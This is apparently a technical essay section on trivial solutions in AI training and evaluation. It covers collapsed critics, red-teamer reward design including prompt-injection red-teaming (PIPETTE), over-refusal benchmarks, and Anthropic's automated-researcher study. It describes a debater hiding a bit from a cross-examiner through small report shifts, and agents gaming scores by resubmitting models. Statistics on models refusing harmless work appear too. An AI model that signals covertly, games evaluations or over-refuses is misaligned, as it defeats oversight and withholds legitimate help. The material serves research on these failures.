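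In an earlier debate protocol, one debater reports a probability for each step of a computation, and a cross-examiner can challenge any report that seems too inaccurate. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples. A debater can therefore signal a hidden bit by raising every report by a small amount $\Delta$ for one value and lowering every report by $\Delta$ for the other. If $\Delta$ is small enough, the debater's chance of winning barely changes. Over $T$ steps, the information revealed about the bit grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ until the transcript reveals most of it. For the least sensitive computations that the theorem covers, $\Delta$ must be below 1/2,400, so revealing most of the bit would take on the order of a million steps.

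Testing this debate for babbling would show that its messages carry information, but that test alone would not show what the information was about. Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner challenge the average error over a window of recent steps, which exposes a small shift that always goes in the same direction. This requires more work from the judge, and their guarantee covers only constant shifts. A debater could keep the average error near zero by varying the direction of the shift in a pattern known to the intended reader.

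## Critics and red-teamers that repeat one output

A critic that calls every answer wrong can look accurate. If 80 of 100 test answers are wrong, its accuracy is 80%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on wrong answers (100%) and on right ones (0%), is only 50%, the same as random guessing.

The base rate matters in training too. Suppose 80% of the answers under review are wrong and each correct verdict earns a reward of 1. A constant critic that calls every answer wrong averages 0.80, while a critic that judges 75% of both right and wrong answers correctly averages 0.75. Training favours the useless constant critic until the other one gets more than 80% of its verdicts right. Weighting verdicts on right answers four times as heavily as verdicts on wrong answers makes the two groups count equally, so the constant critic averages 0.50 and the other still averages 0.75.

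### Rewarding a critic through the corrected answer

Developers usually want a critic's comments to help another model improve its answer, so they might reward the critic when the corrected answer is right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested this with an "actor" model that answers a mathematics question, reads the critic's comments and revises its answer. Only the critic learns. They tried three rewards:

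- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
- The improvement, which is the revised answer's score minus the original's.
- A correction bonus, which gives 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

In tests on school mathematics with Qwen2.5-3B, rewarding the critic for the revised answer or for the improvement made it too conservative. The actor changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but corrected few additional errors. The correction bonus made the critic too aggressive, so the actor corrected more errors but still tended to change right answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

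It makes sense that the improvement reward had much the same effect as rewarding the revised answer. The original answer's score is fixed before the critic writes anything, so subtracting it does not change the average gradient.

An example shows why the bonus pushes the other way. Suppose the actor first gets 66% of questions right, close to its actual rate in these tests, and keeps its answer if the critic approves. If the critic objects, the actor keeps a right answer 80% of the time and fixes a wrong one 20% of the time.

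| Critic | Share right after revision | Average correction bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.660 | 0.132 |
| Objects to everything | 0.596 | 0.174 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 0.728 | 0.200 |

A critic that cannot yet tell correct outputs from incorrect ones does best by approving everything under one reward and by objecting to everything under the other. A critic that can tell them apart scores highest under both rewards, but training can get stuck on constant approval or constant objection before producing one. Good judgement is also weakly rewarded, because the actor fails to fix the error after four out of five correct objections, and those objections receive no reward.

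Critique-RL directly rewards the critic for correct verdicts. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the actor's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second stage rewards the critic when the revised answer is correct, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and uses a KL penalty to keep the critic close to the first-stage model. The table compares the critics' verdicts with those of a critic that always gives the same one, whose accuracy can be calculated from how often the actor's original answer was correct.

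| Share of verdicts correct (Qwen2.5-3B) | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common verdict every time | 63.1% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Critic before reinforcement learning | 66.5% | 76.3% | 62.0% |
| Rewarded only through the corrected answer | 69.3% | 76.7% | 62.2% |
| Critique-RL | 82.8% | 87.4% | 69.9% |

On the harder MATH problems, the critic before reinforcement learning was barely better than one that always gives the same verdict, and rewarding it based on the actor's corrected answers helped little. Better verdicts also helped the actor, whose accuracy on MATH was 36.9% without a critic, 46.1% with a critic rewarded only through corrected answers, and 48.6% with Critique-RL.

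Both stages contributed to the critic's accuracy. On MATH, 79.7% of its verdicts were correct without the first stage, and 77.7% were correct when the second stage omitted the verdict reward and the KL penalty. On AQuA, that omission left the critic's judgement worse than it had been after the first stage alone.

The verdict reward is still plain accuracy, so it has the base-rate problem described above. The actor was right on 37% to 66% of questions in these tests, which is fairly balanced, and the critic improved on both right and wrong answers. If the actor were right on 95% of questions, the same reward could easily produce a critic that approves everything.

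Rewarding a critic for the corrected answers its critiques lead to can work if the critic already has reasonable judgement. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a programming critic on critiques that a model had written after seeing test results. Only 7.9% of the programming model's solutions were initially right. With this critic's help, the model fixed 3.5% of all its solutions but broke 3.0%. After the critic was trained with reinforcement learning, the model fixed 4.7% and broke 0.9%.

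The critic's verdicts, however, hardly improved during reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues measured them with F1, which they calculated separately for passing and failing programs and then averaged. For failing programs, F1 combines the share of them that the critic identifies with the share of its "fail" verdicts that are correct. The average rose from 61.2% to 68.6% with fine-tuning, and then only to 69.1% with reinforcement learning. A critic that always gives the same verdict does badly on this measure. If 92% of programs fail, always answering "fail" gives an F1 of 96% on failing programs and zero on passing ones, for an average of 48%.

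### Models that always give in

The model that receives criticism can also learn a trivial policy, such as never changing its answer or changing it whenever anyone objects. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) trains models to respond to criticism of their answers to science questions. After each answer, the model receives a stock message that challenges the answer, supports it or neutrally asks the model to check it. The message doesn't reveal the right answer, and the researchers choose its tone at random, so the model cannot learn that an objection means it was wrong.

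Their reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | ReCrit reward | Ordinary final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 | 0 |

ReCrit provides a training signal in some groups where GRPO would otherwise have none. If every response in a group ends with a wrong answer, the final-answer reward is zero for all of them, but ReCrit still penalizes those that started with a right answer.

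ReCrit also discourages changing an answer without good reason. Suppose a model estimates that its first answer is right with probability $p$, that revising a right answer would make it wrong, and that revising a wrong one would fix it half the time. Revising then increases the expected final-answer reward if $p$ is below 33%, but it increases the expected ReCrit reward only if $0.55(1-p) > 1.6p$, which requires $p$ to be below about 26%.

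The penalty for staying wrong pushes the model to revise, so it has to be small. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of questions on which the model corrected its answer from 3.5% to 5.1%. At 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers.

Xu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to a 9-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over three science benchmarks:

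| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Final-answer reward | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Four-case reward, with tuned weights and more emphasis on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| The same, with a separate model choosing the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

With the final-answer reward, the model changed its answers more often, but the changes were no better. The four-case reward increased corrections and reduced harmful changes. The last row is weaker evidence for the reward because much of the extra gain comes from another trained model, and the complete system changed more right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did.

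### Critics that can declare a tie

A critic can also become uninformative because the answers it compares have become equally good. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a language model to reason using only examples of expert answers. The model acts as both a policy, which writes answers, and a critic, which tries to distinguish them from the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's.

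In the simplest version, the critic sees one answer at a time and labels it "expert" or "policy". Once the policy writes as well as the expert, the critic can only guess, so the policy's reward becomes random. Cai and colleagues instead use what they call a relativistic critic, which sees both answers and either chooses one or declares a tie. For mathematics, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy a reward of 0.6.

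If the critic can identify the expert's answer with probability $p$, its expected reward for choosing one is $p$, so it should declare a tie when $p$ is below 0.55. For equally good answers, $p$ is 0.5, so the critic declares a tie and the policy receives 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. Showing the critic pairs would not be enough without the tie option, because it would still have to guess between equally good answers.

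However, the tie option also lets the critic collapse to a single output. A critic that always declares a tie receives a reward of 0.55, which is the best it can do unless it identifies the expert in more than 55% of pairs. The policy then receives 0.6 whatever it writes, so it learns nothing. Cai and colleagues saw this collapse when they stopped the critic from reasoning before its verdict.

When the researchers removed the replay buffer, a store of past answers that supplies half of the critic's training examples, the policy seemed to cycle through tricks that the critic had forgotten. The critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually defaulted to ties again. With both safeguards in place, it declared a tie about 70% of the time, so its verdicts still varied.

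The complete method reached 41.3% accuracy on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.6% without ties and 36.9% with single answers. Removing the critic's reasoning or the replay buffer lowered accuracy to about 35% or 36%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the evidence for the tie option is weaker than for the other components.

### Checking whether reported faults exist

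A critic may give made-up reasons for correct verdicts. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described this problem with CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviewed code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs to create training examples with known errors. They then ranked critiques of those programs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model for the critic.

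Longer critiques found more of the bugs but also contained more invented faults and trivial complaints. OpenAI's researchers managed this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + k \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

A larger $k$ favours thoroughness over restraint. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, partly because they often deleted its comments.

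The choice of training examples may itself encourage a critic to object. Most of the programs CriticGPT was trained on contained a planted bug, so it had relatively few chances to learn when to report no problems. McAleese and colleagues favored these programs because contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and training on those critiques produced worse critics.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a second model to check the critic's reasons. Their critic, which they call a verifier, lists the faults in a mathematical proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. If an expert gave the proof a score of $s$ and the verifier gives $s'$, the basic reward is $1 - |s' - s|$. The verifier can therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score, even if it invents the faults. A verifier that always answers 0.5 also earns at least 0.5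 on every proof.

The researchers asked experts to rate the verifier's analyses and used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier". This model judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's new reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Like the product reward for safe-completions, this reward gives little credit for doing well on one factor and badly on another. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the increase may come from exploiting the meta-verifier's weaknesses.

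Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for how accurate and well justified the self-assessment is. Giving a bad answer and admitting it, as Damani and colleagues' calibration-only model did, gets at most 0.24, while a sound proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

In the last two rounds of training, the verifier and meta-verifier replaced human labelling. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no valid fault was found, the proof received a 1. This procedure guards against a verifier that reports faults in every proof, because the meta-verifier can reject them. It offers less protection against a verifier that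 never reports a fault, since every proof would then be labelled correct and the next verifier would train on those labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, so the verifier had not failed in this way.

### Why red-teamers repeat themselves

Whereas a critic looks for faults in a given answer, a red-teamer looks for prompts on which another model, the target, fails. Developers use these prompts to train the target to resist similar attacks. Success is easy to reward, but if $R(y)$ is the success rate of prompt $y$, a red-teamer with policy $\pi$ maximizes

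$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y)$$

A red-teamer's expected success rate is the average of its prompts' success rates, weighted by how often it uses each one. This average can't exceed the success rate of the best prompt, and the red-teamer reaches that maximum by using that prompt every time. Suppose three prompts work 90%, 88% and 85% of the time. Using them equally gives an average of 87.7%, so the red-teamer does better by using only the first, although the developer would learn more from all three. If several prompts tie for best, the red-teamer still gains nothing by using more than one.

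Rewarding difference alone would not help, because random text is extremely varied. In 2024, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, combined several requirements. They used a language model to produce many different goals for the red-teamer, each with its own test of success, then let the red-teamer make a series of attempts at each goal. The reward is

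$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{difference}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The example term keeps the first attempt close to a sample written for that goal. For later attempts, the difference term replaces it and equals 1 minus the attempt's similarity to the closest earlier one. The length term is meant to stop the red-teamer from padding its attempts to make them look different. Beutel and colleagues kept this term between 0.5 and 1 because a factor near zero would bring the whole reward close to zero.

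They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. One version first removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so that only differences in style counted. In tests on safety violations, attempts were scored as follows, with higher diversity meaning less similar attempts:

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
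|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| An earlier "curiosity" reward for novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Reward for difference from past attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, counting only style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Diversity scores do not always match what a person would see. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity method's attempts looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite the method's higher diversity score.

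Their own red-teamers also mostly ignored the goals. The versions with a difference reward achieved the specific goal they had been given in only 3% of attempts. This is probably because the success term averages a goal-specific test with a general harm classifier. A red-teamer that ignores its goal can still earn half of that term. Multiplying the two scores would prevent this, but the red-teamer would then get almost no reward until it began to meet its goals.

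### Sampling in proportion to reward

Red-teamers can also use the remedy for mode collapse mentioned earlier and choose prompts in proportion to their rewards. Each prompt gets probability $R(y)/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The three prompts in the example above would then have probabilities of about 34%, 33% and 32%.

Nobody can calculate $Z$ for every possible prompt, and earlier methods that estimated it during training were unstable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid it by comparing pairs of prompts:

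$$\mathcal{L} = \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} - \log \frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2$$

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the loss for the pair is zero when the red-teamer is twice as likely to sample the first prompt as the second. The normalizing constant $Z$ would appear in both probabilities, so it cancels in their ratio. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero only if the red-teamer samples every prompt in proportion to its reward. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise.

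Proportional sampling makes small errors in the reward more dangerous. The harm classifier sometimes gave meaningless text a score of 0.2 or 0.3. A red-teamer that maximizes reward would stop producing such text once it found something that scored higher. Under proportional sampling, however, these small rewards can add up to most of the probability, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible prompts. Without a constraint on fluency, the method found no successful attacks. Kwon and colleagues fixed this by giving zero reward to any prompt whose least likely words fall below a probability threshold under a reference model.

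The researchers generated 1,024 prompts with each method and grouped the successful ones by similarity to count distinct attacks. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that maximizes reward.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 36.8% | 4 |
| Earlier proportional sampling | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

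Judged by success rate alone, PPO and Stable-GFlowNet were about equally good. To test whether variety helped the defence, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target to refuse the prompts that each method had found. After training on prompts from the earlier proportional method, the target still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, it failed on only 0.03% of the earlier method's. The target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts therefore resisted a broader range of attacks, though some of this could be over-refusal, since the training examples all taught refusal.

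### Different wording, same strategy

A count of distinct attacks depends on how researchers define "distinct". In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined red-teaming for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. They compared two existing red-teamers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's designers had studied rewards for differences in wording or embeddings, and PISmith rewards less predictable word choices.

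Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also supplied more attacks for training the defence. Yet the model trained on PISmith's attacks with reinforcement learning was more vulnerable than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The most effective of three new attacks succeeded against it on 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained against RL-Hammer.

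PISmith's data led to a weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method. However, there were only 40 test tasks, and one of those differences was a single task and another was two. The results show that a higher success rate in red-teaming doesn't guarantee a better defence, but they are too few to show that it usually produces a worse one.

He and colleagues suggest that the red-teamers met their diversity requirements by rewording a few strategies. To test this, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details of the task. They then used sparse dictionary learning, which finds a small set of components that can be combined to approximate all the descriptions. Another language model rated how completely these known strategies explained a new attack, and they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

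If a red-teamer keeps finding useful strategies, its growing collection should explain unfamiliar attacks better and better. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or declined after early training. PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, reached about 0.60 by rewarding new strategies directly. If $E$ is the score for how well known strategies explain an attack, the extra reward is

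$$r_{\text{coverage}} = \text{success} \times (1 - E)$$

Success is 0 or 1, so an unusual attack that fails earns nothing. A reworded version of a known strategy has an $E$ close to 1, so it earns almost nothing. PIPETTE regularly updates its collection of strategies because otherwise the red-teamer could find one new strategy and repeat it. It also keeps the old strategies so that the red-teamer can't return to them for reward, much as Cai and colleagues' replay buffer stops a critic from forgetting. The reward still depends on language models' descriptions and ratings, so a red-teamer might learn to make an old strategy look new to those models.

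Researchers also have to guard against a trivial solution for the defending agent, which can resist injected instructions by abandoning its work whenever something looks suspicious. In the initial experiments, the agent received a reward of 1 only if it completed the user's task and did not carry out the injected one. Even so, a Llama model trained this way completed only 26% to 30% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. When the researchers trained it to imitate correct actions instead, the figure fell to about 16%.

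PIPETTE therefore adds feedback on individual tokens, which helps the agent learn where a failed attempt went wrong. With the complete method, attacks that adapted to the agent succeeded on at most 10% of tasks across three models, and the agents did almost as well on ordinary tasks as they had before training. Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the defender's training, these results do not show how much of the improvement came from finding more varied strategies.

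## Evaluation checks that expose a trivial solution

PIPETTE also tested its defending agents on ordinary tasks and found that they had become less useful. Checks for trivial solutions can take anywhere from a few minutes of arithmetic to weeks of monitoring real traffic, so it makes sense to start with the quickest.

### Scoring a useless model

Before trusting a metric, a developer can work out how it would score a model that refuses everything, always gives the same label or returns a blank. If any of these scores as well as the trained model, the metric can't show that training worked. Plain accuracy often fails this check, but balanced accuracy passes.

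*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a score that is easy to check in this way. It combines two kinds of error on XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones:

$$E = \frac{250}{450}\, r + \frac{200}{450}\, c$$

Here $r$ is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, fully or partly, and $c$ is the share of harmful prompts that it answers in full. Refusing everything gives an error of 0.556 and answering everything gives 0.444, so only an error below 0.444 is evidence that a model can tell the prompts apart. The same paper also reports the share of harmless prompts answered on FalseReject, another set of requests that look dangerous but aren't. A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on FalseReject, so that score means little without a safety score.

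Researchers also need to check the tool that grades the answers. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 correctly labels a refusal as safe, so it can't detect over-refusal. The paper detects over-refusal by searching for typical refusal phrases. But a blank answer contains nothing harmful and no refusal phrase, so a model that returned only blank answers could pass both tests.

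Leaving refusals out of an average causes a similar problem, as it did when Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over safe answers. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests whether models can find a question hidden in a story. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. Its average is nearly perfect over those 14 but can't exceed 2.3% over all 600. The high average is better evidence of what the model can do, while the low one is better evidence of what a user would get. *EnigmaForge* also includes a trivial baseline called "story-copy" and, as it should, marks all 600 of its outputs as invalid.

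### Pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts, 25 of each of ten types, that are worded like dangerous requests. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others set violence in a video game, ask for a definition, or ask for a fictional character's private details. *XSTest* also contains 200 harmful prompts, made by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones, so that killing a Python process became killing a person. There are fewer harmful prompts because some are the counterpart of two harmless ones. They are meant to catch a model that answers everything, which would get a perfect score on the harmless prompts.

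In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully or partly refused 59.6% of the harmless prompts. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed something violent in a safe setting, such as a game. A Mistral model refused only 1.6% of the harmless prompts but complied with extremely unsafe requests. GPT-4 refused 8.4% of the harmless prompts and all but one of the harmful ones.

A developer can make the test stricter by giving credit for a pair only if the model answers the harmless prompt and refuses the harmful one. A model that refuses everything or answers everything then scores zero, and one that refuses at random scores at most 25%.

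Writing prompts by hand is slow, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated it. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five that only sound harmful. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe, which produced about 80,000 harmless prompts. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. A separate set of 600 harmful prompts detects models that answer everything.

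Some of the "harmless" prompts are probably harmful. In a check against expert labels, the voting models accepted 16% of the harmful prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the candidates were harmful, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be too. That would be about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the number of prompts in the hard subset. Since models tend to refuse harmful prompts, selecting prompts that several models refused could concentrate the wrongly accepted ones in the hard subset. A model that refuses nothing in that subset might therefore be answering harmful prompts.

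Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates new prompts for each evaluation, found a correlation of 0.84 among more recent models. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. Ranking models by safety alone would therefore partly rank them by how often they refuse harmless prompts.

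### Over-refusal in 2026

Current models do very well on XSTest but can still over-refuse. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026. The models refused almost none of the XSTest prompts but many of those in newer sets. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate computer environments in text, was not designed to provoke refusals, but four Claude models refused between 41% and 80% of its items, nearly always citing restrictions on harmful cyber content. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of the questions about laboratory protocols in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026).

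| Test | Models | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless prompts | Six commercial models | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| FalseReject | The same six | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% (17.4% by a filter, 6.2% by the model) |
| GlobeBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% |
| GlobeBench | Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% |
| Laboratory protocols | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 | 0% |
| Laboratory protocols | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.1% |

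Over-refusal now depends heavily on the subject and on the filters around a model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned only six responses on a test of diagnosing rare diseases, while three other models refused nothing. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology questions 91.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time, though it used only 12 such questions, each asked five times.

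Refusals also depend on what comes earlier in the conversation. Jordan asked nine models for negative opinions about types of institution, either directly or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. Asking the factual question first made all nine models less likely to comply, by 4 to 35 percentage points. XSTest and OR-Bench test each prompt in a fresh conversation, so they would not detect this effect.

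### How training spoils a benchmark

A model can learn, as the Mistral circuit-breaker model did, to answer XSTest's 250 harmless prompts without becoming better at recognizing harmless requests. Lu and colleagues also trained on those prompts, so their results on four other over-refusal tests are better evidence than their XSTest scores. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by training TARS on OR-Bench prompts and testing it on XSTest, whose prompts come from a different distribution.

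A benchmark can also lose its value as a test when developers use it to tune a system, even if they don't train on it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) chose the thresholds of a safety filter so that it would raise the refusal rate on OR-Bench by at most 5 percentage points. A low refusal rate on OR-Bench would then show only that they had set the thresholds correctly. They measured over-refusal on other data, including real conversations.

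Newly generated prompts, like those of *SSP-Bench*, are harder to train on in advance. Models' scores on these prompts correlated weakly and negatively with their scores on XSTest. One likely reason is that most models now score so well on XSTest that the remaining differences are mostly noise.

### Measuring the spread of outputs

Average quality can stay high while a model's outputs become repetitive. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

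One way to measure diversity is to sort outputs into categories and calculate their entropy. If a share $p_k$ of the outputs falls into category $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 when every output falls into one category and $\log_2 K$ when $K$ categories are equally common. Varied outputs can still be useless, though, if they don't depend on the prompt. Mutual information, the measure behind the information bottleneck, detects this. In the example from the beginning, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, suppose a developer records only whether the model refuses, and that policy B refused the five harmless prompts it failed to answer usefully:

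| Policy | Entropy of its decisions | Information about whether the prompt is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A, refuses everything | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Refuses at random, half the time | 1 | 0 |
| B, distinguishes the prompts with some errors | 0.997 | 0.64 |

Entropy alone would rank the random policy first. Mutual information shows that only B's decisions depend on the prompt. But a model that did the exact opposite of B would get the same mutual information score, so a developer still needs to measure quality.

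### Testing general ability

A capability gate is a pass-or-fail test that rejects a safety method if it damages a model's general abilities. It catches models that output gibberish or can no longer do arithmetic, but it often misses over-refusal because ordinary test questions don't sound dangerous, so researchers also need to test harmless prompts that look harmful. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two jailbreak defences. Models using them refused fewer than 1% of questions on science, mathematics and programming, but their refusals rose by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful.

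The scoring method also affects whether an evaluation exposes a trivial solution. Researchers often score MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by checking which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability of coming next. A model that would refuse every question in conversation could still score well, because it never has to write an answer.

### Automated researchers as a test of the checks

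In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a study in which AI agents developed safety training methods for small open models. For each of ten problems, such as deception or hallucination, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. With so many attempts at raising a score, they had a good chance of finding any easy shortcut the evaluation allowed, which made the study a demanding test of these checks.

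The agents optimized three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ numbers. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its overall score is zero:

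| Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 43% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

An evaluation excludes a useless model only if at least one benchmark penalizes uselessness. If every benchmark consisted of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would close all the gaps and score 100%. The agents' instructions stated that refusing, hedging or always rejecting could not raise the score. One hallucination benchmark, for example, checked that an answer was useful as well as faithful to its source.

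Each problem also had a hidden benchmark, which the agents' instructions never identified and their user account could not read. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. Chen and colleagues then used these results to choose which methods to test further, so the hidden benchmark was no longer independent evidence for the chosen methods. To get independent evidence, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and then grades the responses. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every audit.

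The researchers also tried giving agents a single benchmark. On resistance to prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was developed for. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it did worse than the untrained model. The agents never saw the test prompts, so repeated scoring alone was enough to make the benchmark unreliable.

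Single benchmarks also rewarded refusal. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, methods that failed a separate over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. On another benchmark, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while passing required at least 58%.

### What the capability gate missed

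Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K math problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

The winning methods passed the gate, but instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five problems. The researchers acknowledge that the gate generally misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so passing it can rule out a collapse but not smaller damage.

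The size of a test limits how small a drop in score it can detect. With 200 prompts and a score of 70%, a 95% confidence interval extends about 6.4 points in each direction, so two models' intervals stop overlapping only when their scores are about 13 points apart. Detecting a 3-point drop this way would take around 3,600 prompts. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt would usually be more sensitive and would not require a larger test.

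Each drop was within the margin of error, but if training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The runs weren't fully independent, since they used only five different target models, but the most likely explanation is that the methods did some damage.

A gate also becomes less reliable when a developer can keep trying to pass it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted essentially the same model, hoping random variation would raise its score.

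### Gates for over-refusal and evaluation awareness

In two larger runs, Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents a week to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The score came from 548 Petri conversations per model. The plain geometric mean was too strict here, because a behaviour that was already nearly perfect had little room to improve and could easily reduce the whole score to zero. They therefore used

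$$S = \frac{k}{10}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i\right)^{1/k}$$

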